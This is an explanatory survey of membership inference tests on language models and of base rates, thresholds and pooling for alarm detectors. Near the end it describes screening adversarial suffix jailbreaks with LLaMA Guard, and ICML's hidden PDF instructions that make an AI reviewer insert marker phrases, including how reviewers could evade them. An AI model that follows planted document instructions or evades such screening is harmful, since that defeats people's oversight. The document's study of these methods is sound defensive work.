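Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how well the texts can be separated without using the language model. Their simplest baseline guessed that a text was training data if it mentioned no date from 2023 or later. At a 5% false positive rate, it identified 52.3% of WikiMIA's training texts, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack, Min-K%++. They then trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order, on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest. It identified 94.7% of the training texts among them, well above the 79% of the 2026 method mentioned earlier.

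They found similar problems in seven other test sets. The table shows four of them alongside WikiMIA.

| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (older and newer books) | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier ones and one later month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
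| arXiv papers, two neighboring months | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

For the first arXiv set, the baseline only had to check whether a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later. Using neighboring months removed most, but not all, of the difference. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than those from February to contain "GPT-4", which was released in March, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term connected with a conference deadline.

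Despite these results, the attacks may still detect a real effect of training, but WikiMIA can't separate that effect from the lower probability a model gives to text about new subjects. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, tried to reduce the difference in content by comparing old and new versions of the same Wikipedia summaries. This keeps the subject the same, but the newer version can still mention newer events.

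### Texts that are almost in the training data

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues gave an early warning about comparing texts from different dates. They tested five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public collection called the Pile. Because the Pile has its own training and test portions, they could compare texts from the same sources and period. No attack had an AUROC above 0.6 on any source except GitHub code. On the Pile as a whole, the attacks' AUROCs against the largest model (12 billion parameters) were between 0.51 and 0.56.

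Replacing the unseen Wikipedia texts with articles from August 2023 or later raised the AUROC of the loss from 0.516 to 0.680 for the same model, and that of the reference score from 0.579 to 0.796. The attacks seemed to improve, although only the comparison texts had changed.

Duan and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results on the fair comparison. The models saw most of their huge training set only about once, and many of the "unseen" texts were partly in that training set. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in an unseen biomedical paper also appeared in the training set, as did 77% of those in unseen GitHub code. Such overlap is unavoidable because texts share quotations, stock phrases and standard blocks of code.

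When Duan and colleagues kept only unseen texts that had an overlap of 20% or less with the training data, the attacks did much better. The AUROC of Min-K% on biomedical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792. But this filter selects the unseen texts that are least like the training data, which makes the comparison less fair. They warn against using it to build benchmarks.

The loss attack can also miss near-copies of training texts. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in some training texts with tokens of similar meaning. At a threshold that flagged 10% of texts the model had never seen, the attack flagged only 2.5% of the altered arXiv texts and 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia texts. The substitutes were less predictable than the original words, so the near-copies looked even less like training data than ordinary unseen texts did. "No" is the correct answer if the question is whether the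 model trained on that exact string, but a privacy auditor would want to know if an altered text revealed the same secret launch date as the original.

### Before and after a checkpoint

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, make the comparison fairer by taking the unseen text from training data the model has not reached yet. Developers usually shuffle the training data before training, and some publish both the order and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Because of the shuffling, only chance determines whether the model was trained on a text before a given checkpoint or after it.

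This also avoids a flaw in the usual split into training and test portions. If a collection contains two copies of a rare document, removing duplicates leaves one when both are in the training portion, but may leave both when they are in the test portion, because the usual filter only compares test texts with training texts. The two portions then differ slightly. Wang and colleagues cite a bag-of-words classifier that separated some portions of this kind with an AUROC of up to 0.86.

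They applied their design to Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at a checkpoint more than 95% of the way through the first pass over the data. Blind classifiers had AUROCs of 0.490 to 0.505, so they gave no evidence that the comparison was unfair. Six attacks, including the loss, zlib, Min-K% and Min-K%++, had AUROCs of 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance on any model. On OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the attacks' AUROCs were 0.490 to 0.521.

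Each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.013, so a true value of 0.52 could easily have gone undetected, but a value of 0.60 could not. The tests also average over all kinds of text, so they don't rule out better results on a particular source, such as computer code.

### Matching quality, dates and wording

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, got higher scores with a different design. They used OLMo 2, whose developers published the data for all three stages of its training: pre-training, a shorter "mid-training" stage on selected data, and post-training. For each of nine kinds of data, they built the two groups in three steps:

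1. They collected unseen texts from the same source. Where the developers had used a quality threshold, they took texts that had only just missed it.
2. They removed any unseen text if 20% or more of its 13-grams, or runs of 13 consecutive tokens, appeared in the training data.
3. They searched the training data for a group of equal size and total length with similar word frequencies, and with similar dates and quality scores where these existed.

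A bag-of-words classifier had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.52 on every kind of data. Fifteen attacks that need no labeled examples, tested on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, had an average AUROC of 0.58. The best was the simple zlib score, which averaged 0.68. Min-K%++, the best attack on WikiMIA, reached only 0.56, ten points below the older Min-K%. Attacks that learned from labeled examples did no better than zlib.

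Results differ greatly between kinds of data, which the averages don't show. The table shows the average AUROC of the eight most effective attacks and how often each text appeared in training.

| Data | Stage | Average appearances | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | Pre-training | 9.00 | 0.62 |
| Web pages about math | Pre-training | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Math questions from an online forum | Mid-training | 6.00 | 0.61 |
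| GSM8K (school math problems) | Mid-training | 6.00 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K with worked solutions | Post-training | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| MATH with worked solutions | Post-training | 1.50 | 0.74 |

Problems that people had written or collected for a math dataset were much easier to detect than all the other texts, including those about math. GSM8K was even easier to detect in the newer OLMo 3, where the five best attacks had AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00.

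Shi, Xiang and colleagues also made an unfair version of the benchmark by choosing the training texts at random instead of matching them. Every attack's AUROC changed significantly on at least three of the seven kinds of data they could test this way, in one case by 0.42. The direction of the change was unpredictable. On web pages about math, the unfair comparison raised perplexity's AUROC by 0.29 and lowered zlib's by 0.31. A mismatched benchmark can therefore make a working attack look useless or a useless attack look effective, and subtracting a fixed amount can't correct its results.

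### Why do the two benchmarks disagree?

CheckMIABench and OLMo-Detect use different models and texts, so comparing them can't isolate a single cause of the gap between their results. The type of data explains part of the gap. Without the three sets of curated math problems, the effective attacks' average AUROC on OLMo-Detect is only 0.59. The differences between training stages also shrink from 0.17 to 0.06, so the stage seems to matter little.

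That still leaves a gap between 0.59 and 0.50. The filter in step 2 might explain it, since Duan and colleagues raised AUROCs with a similar one. The step 2 filter removes unseen texts that share many phrases with the training data, but it isn't applied to the training texts. The remaining unseen texts could therefore have rarer phrasing, which would raise their surprisal. A bag-of-words classifier wouldn't detect this because it ignores word order. This is a conjecture, and the effect could be small, because runs of 13 tokens recur much less often than runs of seven words. The pre-training sets also have only 150 to 268 texts in each group, so their AUROCs are imprecise.

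Repetition is the likely explanation, and a randomized experiment shows that it can matter a lot. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. The control was the Allen Institute's own model, which saw the same data in the same order without the insertions.

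Documents that appeared once in the training text were an average of 0.022 nats per token easier to predict than their partners, which lowers perplexity by about 2%. For scientific papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew in proportion to the number of copies. Most of the papers became detectable at a 1% false positive rate somewhere between four and eight copies.

But repetition doesn't explain why curated math is so easy to detect. On OLMo-Detect, general web pages appeared nine times on average and were still hard to detect, while GSM8K problems with worked solutions appeared only 1.25 times. The model may have seen the same problems in other wordings, which a count of copies could miss, or the problems' fixed format may make them easier to detect. The benchmark doesn't directly support either explanation.

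Timing could matter too, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. CheckMIABench's training texts come from the whole period before the checkpoint, so the model had seen most of them long before it. Banaei and colleagues found that documents from the first 4,000 of about 24,000 training steps kept only 21% of their peak effect. But by the end of training, it made little difference when the model had seen a document.

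### What reference models add

The attacks in both benchmarks mostly use the tested model alone. Someone with enough computing power can instead train other models with and without the disputed text, to learn how much the text's surprisal should change. The best-known attack of this kind, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), compares the tested model's loss $\ell$ on the text with the losses of both groups:

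$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{models that trained on the text})}{p(\ell \mid \text{models that did not})}$$

Suppose a text's loss follows a bell curve across models, centered on 2.96 nats per token for models that trained on the text and 3.00 for those that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.04 in both groups. If the tested model's loss is 2.94, that loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the model trained on the text as if it didn't. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the model trained on the text is now 73%.

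In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to test how well attacks that use reference models detect training text. They used 128 reference models per attack, because doubling that number raised the AUROC by only 0.2%. When models were trained for a single pass on a standard amount of data for their size, the AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Even a single pass therefore leaves a detectable trace, which attacks that use less compute had mostly failed to find. The results also suggest a limit on what those attacks could achieve under similar conditions.

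More passes over the training data made detection easier. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUROC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. At very low false positive rates, however, later passes sometimes lowered the true positive rate.

For many texts, the attack had close to a 50% chance of a correct identification, and a different random order of the training data could reverse the result. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were. Hayes and colleagues estimated that even the easiest of these 713 to reproduce would have taken the model about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

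Banaei and colleagues had an even better reference, a model that differed from the tested model only in the inserted documents. For documents that the tested model had trained on once, the test's AUROC was 0.767, but its true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate was only 3.8%. If an auditor checked 1,000 documents and the model had trained on 100 of them, the test would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag nine. Standardizing each token's score and setting a separate threshold for each source raised the true positive rate to 31.4%, but no outsider has a reference model this good. Without any reference, the AUROCs were within 0.07 of chance.

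One reason is that training on some documents also makes similar ones easier to predict. ArXiv papers that the researchers never inserted were 0.042 nats per token easier to predict than they were for the Allen Institute's model. Inserted arXiv papers gained only 0.023 nats per token more than their partners. An auditor who saw only that a paper had become more predictable could easily conclude that the model had trained on it.

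*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about LiRA in general. When a model doesn't overfit and training texts are a small share of the candidates, many more of the attack's positive results are wrong, but its ranking of the candidates is still informative.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuned models are much easier to test, because fine-tuning leaves a clearer trace and the base model is often available for comparison. But the average drop in surprisal from the base model to the tuned one can mislead, because fine-tuning may make a few technical terms far more predictable in every text on the subject, including texts the model wasn't trained on.

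Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, therefore count small improvements instead of averaging them. They slide windows of several sizes along the text and record in what share of the windows the tuned model has the lower loss. Here are two invented texts of ten tokens, with windows of a single token for simplicity:

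| | Training text | Unseen text |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in surprisal (nats) | eight tokens at 0.2, two at −0.1 | one token at 5.0, nine at −0.1 |
| Average drop | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Share of windows that improved | 80% | 10% |

One technical term makes the average pick the wrong text, but the count still picks the right one. Over eleven datasets, the method had a mean AUROC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier attack. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 14.6% of training texts instead of 5.2%, which is a large improvement but still misses most of them.

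### Pooling weak evidence

A test that is nearly useless on a single text can work well on a group of a thousand. If scores are independent and follow bell curves, the gap between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations of those averages, grows with the square root of the group size. A score with an AUROC of 0.55 on single texts would then reach 0.95 on averages of about 170 texts.

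*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) tests whether a model trained on a whole dataset by combining many membership scores. It uses one part of the data to learn which scores are useful, then compares the suspect texts with unseen ones on the other part. With 1,000 texts, it distinguished the training and validation portions of the Pile for Pythia-12B, with p-values always below 0.1, a lenient threshold that one test in ten would meet by chance. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) extends the approach to single long documents, which it splits into paragraphs.

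Under good conditions, a few documents can be enough to detect training on a collection. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs to detect it 80% of the time at a 5% significance level. With a reference model that had trained on the same data in a different order, they needed 14. With the publicly downloadable checkpoint from before the final training stage, they needed 87.

Pooling also makes a test more sensitive to any unfairness in the comparison. If a publisher's old articles are slightly easier to predict than the new ones used for comparison, a test on 1,000 articles may detect that difference with great confidence, even if the model trained on none of them. The documents in the 13 pairs were matched in advance, and a coin flip decided which ones the model saw, but an ordinary collection has neither safeguard.

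### Can a test prove that a model trained on a text?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no membership test can give convincing evidence about an arbitrary text in a commercial model, however good the test becomes. Their reason is that nobody can measure its false positive rate. Let $x$ be the disputed text, $D_0$ the training data without it, $T(f,x)$ the score that a model $f$ gives the text, and $S$ the range of scores that would lead to an accusation. The rate that matters is

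$$\mathrm{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \mathrm{Train}(D_0)}\big[\,T(f,x) \in S\,\big]$$

The false positive rate for a particular text is the chance of wrongly accusing a developer of training on it, taken over all the models the developer might have produced without it. To measure this rate, the accuser would have to know the rest of the training data and train new models. Existing tests instead use one model and measure how often they wrongly flag other texts.

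The two rates can be very different. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain article would still predict its text very well, while none would predict the comparison articles well. The test would appear to have a false positive rate of zero, but it would have a 50% chance of wrongly identifying this article as training text.

Comparing a published text with unpublished drafts isn't a fair test of whether a model trained on the text, even if the author chose at random which version to publish. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that trained on Wikipedia and fan pages, but never on the books, would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because publishing the books spread that name to those pages.

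Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) offer a partial reply in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*. They try to limit the share of errors in a list of identified texts instead of proving individual cases. They rank each candidate against texts that the model can't have seen. If only one of 99 such texts looks more like training data than the candidate does, the candidate's p-value is $(1+1)/(99+1)$, or 0.02. They then use a standard procedure for multiple tests to decide how many candidates to accept. On WikiMIA, with a 5% error target, the method had an error rate of 4.94%, compared with 13.11% for an earlier method.

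The guarantee holds only if the known unseen texts come from the same distribution as the unseen texts among the candidates. Liu and colleagues suggest using texts from after the model's cutoff date. That works on WikiMIA, where all the unseen texts are recent. In a real dispute, even the candidates that the model never saw would usually predate the cutoff, so the flaw that Das and colleagues identified would return.

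The argument is also weaker for open models. If a developer publishes its data and methods, an auditor can train a similar model without the disputed text, as Banaei and colleagues did on a small scale. A developer can also hold out randomly chosen texts before training and use them to measure the test's error rate. The argument remains strong when the developer keeps its data secret, as is usual in cases that reach court.

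Accused developers have further grounds to object. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flagged unseen items that closely resembled a training item, so a developer could show a judge that the same test also flags data it never used. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) shows that someone who can plant text in the training data can make a test give the wrong answer. A dishonest author could use this to create evidence for a baseless lawsuit.

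Zhang and colleagues consider three kinds of evidence sound:

- **Random canaries.** Before publishing, the owner draws a random string from a list and hides it in the page's code. If the list has 1,000 strings and the real one is among the ten that the model finds most predictable, the false positive rate is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. This works because the string has no influence on the rest of the web.
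- **Watermarks.** The owner slightly favors certain words, chosen with a secret random key, and later looks for the same preference in the model's output.
- **Extraction.** The model reproduces a long and distinctive passage from a short prompt, which would almost never happen by chance.

The first two require action before a text is published, so they can't help with texts already online. Extraction works only for memorized texts, which are a small part of a model's training data.

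### Benchmark contamination and copyright

A model trained on a benchmark's questions may score high without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that most benchmarks lack a fair comparison set for membership tests, which seem suited to detecting this contamination. Such a set would need questions that the model has not seen and that nobody could tell from the originals by reading them. GSM8K is an exception because researchers later commissioned GSM1k, a new set designed to match it in difficulty and solution length.

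Braun describes a test that needs no second set of questions. Researchers usually publish a benchmark as a file with its questions in a fixed order. A model that wasn't trained on the file should be no more likely to give the highest probability to that order than to any other. An auditor can shuffle the questions 99 times and compute the model's probability for the original order and each shuffled one. If the original is more probable than all 99, the p-value is 1/100. The test is valid, but it misses contamination through paraphrases, or through questions that appeared one at a time in the training text.

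Examining models' internal activations has not solved the problem so far. Braun trained classifiers on these activations, after correcting for differences between the texts, and found no contamination in any test, including those on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. One audit result had a p-value of 0.0075, but it rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for the uncertainty in the correction.

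The OLMo results suggest that contamination with school math problems may be easier to detect than most contamination, since GSM8K is itself a benchmark. For a benchmark made of ordinary web text, a negative result is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it.

In a copyright dispute, an owner's chance of proving that a model trained on its text depends on how much text it has and what it did before publishing. A novelist with one book that the model saw once has little chance of proving this from probabilities alone. A news publisher could test thousands of articles together, but it needs comparable articles that the model certainly didn't see, and unpublished drafts or newer articles may not be comparable. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) adds that evidence for court has to hold up against a developer with reasons to hide what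 it used, and finds that existing tests respond mostly to wording and to differences between groups of texts. Proof of training may not decide the case. In a 2025 lawsuit by authors against Anthropic, the company's use of books was not in doubt, and the court held that training on them did not violate copyright law.

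## What should follow when a score raises an alarm?

The right response to an alarm depends on how likely the alarm is to be correct. That depends on the detector's error rates and on **prevalence**, the share of inputs that are targets. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector has a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. In a million prompts, it catches 900 of the 1,000 attacks but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

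If $\pi$ is the prevalence, the share of alarms that are right, called the **precision**, is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

The table applies this formula to the same detector.

| Prevalence | Correct alarms per million prompts | False alarms per million prompts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
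| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

In many test sets, half the inputs are attacks, as in the last row, so a detector can do very well in testing and still produce mostly false alarms in use. When attacks are rare, lowering the FPR improves precision far more than raising the TPR. At a prevalence of 0.1%, catching every attack would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the FPR to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

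Operators rarely know how common adversarial suffixes are in their inputs. Alshaalan and Rodrigues cite deployment logs in which 3% to 10% of inputs were toxic or unsafe. Those figures cover all kinds of unsafe requests, so adversarial suffixes are probably much rarer.

Accuracy, the share of all inputs that a detector labels correctly, does not reveal this problem. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the detector above is 99.0% accurate, but a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. In *Pangram is not an oracle*, Emily Bender (2026) argues that users need both error rates and criticizes Pangram for publishing case studies that give only one.

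### Thresholds go out of date

A detector's FPR applies only to the kind of input used to set its threshold. Suppose the FPR is 1% when a chatbot's users all write ordinary English. Later, 10% of the harmless prompts contain code, and the detector flags 20% of those. The overall FPR rises to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%, and users who send code get about 70% of the false alarms.

An operator who tracks only the overall false positive rate (FPR) would not see who is affected. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend recalibrating regularly and checking the FPR separately for each language and domain. The rate of missed detections also varies by subject. In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests on rewritten abstracts, Pangram missed 45.2% of health sciences abstracts and 26.5% of social sciences abstracts.

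A detector can miss text from a new model even though its false alarm rate hasn't changed, because human writing still gets the same scores. Nakajima and Mizuno trained classifiers on a vendor's earlier models and tested them on its next version. In 18 of 20 tests, the classifiers still caught over 85% of the rewrites at a 1% FPR. The exceptions were Muse-Glimmer, described earlier, and GPT-5, for which they caught only 26.6%. These sudden failures are a reason to retest a detector whenever a major model comes out, instead of once a year.

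Updating a detector can also make it worse on older models. Classifiers trained on the three GPT-5.6 versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Comparing word frequencies could provide an early warning, since classifiers generally transferred less well between models whose word frequencies differed more (rank correlation −0.85). An operator can measure this difference from a sample of the new model's text.

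The detector may also change. A likelihood-based detector needs a new threshold if its operator replaces the scoring model, because two models can give the same text very different perplexities. Vendors also update commercial detectors. Pangram retired one version on September 30, 2026, shortly after Nakajima and Mizuno had finished testing it.

### Combining detectors

An operator could run several detectors and flag a text if any of them raises an alarm. This catches more targets but also causes more false alarms. Nakajima and Mizuno trained one classifier for each of their 23 model versions and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. Together, the classifiers would flag about 21% of human abstracts ($1 - 0.99^{23}$) if their errors were independent, and 1% if their errors were identical. They actually flagged 11.9%, so their errors partly overlapped.

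Nakajima and Mizuno also trained a single "pooled" classifier on rewrites from all 23 versions. The table includes the results for Muse-Glimmer, the newest model and the hardest to detect.

| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 classifiers, each with its own threshold | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 23 classifiers, one threshold for the whole screen | 1.1% | 16.4% |
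| One pooled classifier | 0.8% | 33.8% |

For the second row, they converted each classifier's score for a text into a percentile among human abstracts, took the highest of the 23 percentiles, and set one threshold on that number. This removed most of the false alarms and still missed half as many Muse-Glimmer rewrites as the pooled classifier did. An operator who combines detectors should therefore set the threshold using the false positive rate of the combination.

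These classifiers learned from labeled examples and do not use likelihood scores, but the arithmetic is the same for any group of detectors.

Requiring two detectors to agree has the opposite effect. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates as the one in the opening example, and their errors are independent. Both would flag 810 of the 1,000 attacks and only about 100 harmless prompts, so 89% of the prompts flagged by both would be attacks. However, two perplexity filters would probably flag many of the same harmless code snippets, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence of an attack.

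### A cheap check before a costly one

A detector with many false alarms can still help decide which prompts need a check that takes more computation. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their entropy detector, which looks for lasting rises in a model's uncertainty, to decide when to call LLaMA Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. LLaMA Guard is itself a language model, so each call took about half a second on a high-end chip. The entropy detector adds almost no computation if the chatbot's own model has already processed the prompt.

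The test used 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) were suffix attacks. Prompts with low entropy scores skipped the safety classifier and counted as harmless.

| Set-up | Attacks caught | Precision | Calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1 alone | 85% | 77% | |
| Entropy detector, then LLaMA Guard 1 | 82% | 81% | 42.2% |
| LLaMA Guard 2 alone | 67% | 81% | |
| Entropy detector, then LLaMA Guard 2 | 65% | 81% | 33.8% |

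With LLaMA Guard 1, the entropy detector saved 7,301 calls, or a little over an hour of computing time, but missed about 20 more attacks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a successful attack could do. The best windowed perplexity filters saved only 18.2% and 13.5% of calls with the two versions of LLaMA Guard. Whole-prompt perplexity saved almost none, partly because the researchers had chosen harmless prompts with high perplexity.

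The savings may be smaller on new traffic because Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose these thresholds using results on the same prompts. They picked the thresholds with the largest savings among those that matched the best F1 score to two decimal places. The thresholds with the highest F1 gave savings of 22.3% and 16.7%.

The test also contained only one kind of attack. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that plainly worded malicious requests have about the same entropy as normal ones. Many of these malicious requests would therefore never reach the safety classifier, even though it might have recognized them from their meaning.

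### Who can compute the scores?

All of these scores require token probabilities. A company that runs its own model has them, but many commercial services don't share them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to models from many providers. Of the 710 model endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Most providers that returned them did so for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, though some gave only five or eight.

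Access to log-probabilities has become less reliable since then. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned them but Gemini 3.0 Pro does not, and that Anthropic's Claude has never returned them.

Even services that share token probabilities may not provide them for the user's input, which is where a prompt filter needs them. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists OpenAI and DeepSeek among the services that give probabilities for tokens in the model's answer.

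A list of 20 tokens is also incomplete. If the actual token isn't on the list, its surprisal is unknown, and the tokens of a gibberish suffix would often be missing. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) treats all the missing tokens as a single option when estimating entropy, and predicts that this gives a slight underestimate. The error can be larger in open-ended text. If the missing tokens have a combined probability of 10%, spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, the estimate is too low by $0.1 \times \log 1{,}000$, or 0.69 nats.

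Sampling a model's answers many times gives rough estimates of the probabilities, but *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that this loses the efficiency of a single pass. A token with a probability of 1% appears about once in 100 samples. Taking 100 samples at every position of a 200-token prompt would require 20,000 samples, and many of the estimates would still be poor.

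Prompt filters and detectors of machine-written text can avoid this problem by scoring text with an open model, as NVIDIA's filter does with GPT-2. The membership tests described earlier can't do this, because they measure how training changed a particular model and so need that model's own probabilities.

### From a second look to a rejected paper

Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is right, $C_F$ the cost of acting on a false alarm, and $C_M$ the cost of ignoring a correct one. Acting is worthwhile if

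$$p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F$$

At the 8% precision of the opening example, acting on an alarm is justified only if ignoring an attack is at least 11 times as harmful as acting on a false alarm. Half a second of extra checking could easily meet that condition, but blocking the user's request might not. Rejecting someone's work requires a much higher probability that the alarm is correct. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the ghostwriter Sally McGraw describes how a prospective client dismissed her writing sample because several detectors had flagged it. She says she wrote it all herself.

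A 2026 NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, let authors use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. The organizers enforced this rule with Pangram, a trained classifier (NeurIPS, 2026). Pangram splits a paper into windows and flags each window it considers more than 75% likely to contain AI-generated text. The paper's score is the share of its windows that Pangram flags.

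With Pangram's default windows of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of the submissions scored at least 90%. The organizers were concerned that a small amount of AI text could cause Pangram to flag a whole window, so they switched to windows of about 100 words. Only 12.7% of the same submissions then scored at least 90%. But the shorter windows also missed three of ten papers that ChatGPT had written, all of which had scored at least 90% with the default windows.

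The essayist Freddie deBoer (2026) reports a similar inconsistency in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*. He says Pangram labeled a section of about 300 words as entirely AI-written but labeled the 5,000-word essay containing it as entirely human.

The organizers rejected 178 of the track's 969 submissions, or 18.4%, without review and normally without appeal. For another 123 submissions, they gave the authors a chance to prove that they had followed the rule.

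| Pangram score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | Several solo-authored submissions, or another rejected paper by one of the authors | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors provided evidence | 123 |

Base rates are a smaller concern here than with rare attacks, because AI use was common and Pangram's false positive rate seems to be very low. None of 159 papers from a conference held before ChatGPT's release scored 50% or higher. But that test used the default windows, and the organizers' tests on 100-word passages used only ten samples. Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits, but zero errors in ten trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26%. A whole paper would need errors in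 most of its windows to reach a high score, which is much less likely than a single error unless something about the author's style causes them all.

The further conditions are weaker evidence than they may seem. Pangram could misclassify two papers by the same author because of their style, so a second rejection based on its score isn't independent confirmation. An author whom Pangram wrongly flagged would also have declared no AI use. Under these rules, that author could lose the right to appeal at a score of 50%, while an author who admitted using AI could still submit evidence at 85%.

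The score estimates how widespread AI text is in a paper, but the rule depends on what the authors used AI for. NeurIPS acknowledges that authors who use AI extensively but responsibly are often indistinguishable from those who break the rule. The organizers decided that such authors should bear the burden of proof, for example by sharing a version history that shows their ideas came before the AI's edits.

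Another machine learning conference, ICLR (2026), used AI detectors only to choose papers for closer inspection. The organizers acted only if they found concrete evidence of a violation, such as a made-up reference. At least three people reviewed each paper with suspicious references before ICLR rejected it, and authors could appeal. Authors can contest such evidence by showing that the reference exists, but they have no comparable way to disprove a detector's score.

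A third conference, ICML, used hidden instructions instead of general AI detectors to find AI use among reviewers who had agreed to avoid it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The organizers hid text in each paper's PDF telling a language model to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a human reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by accident. A person also checked every match. The organizers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, and rejected 497 papers connected to the reviewers responsible. Reviewers could defeat the method by removing the instructions or editing the review, so it probably missed many violations.
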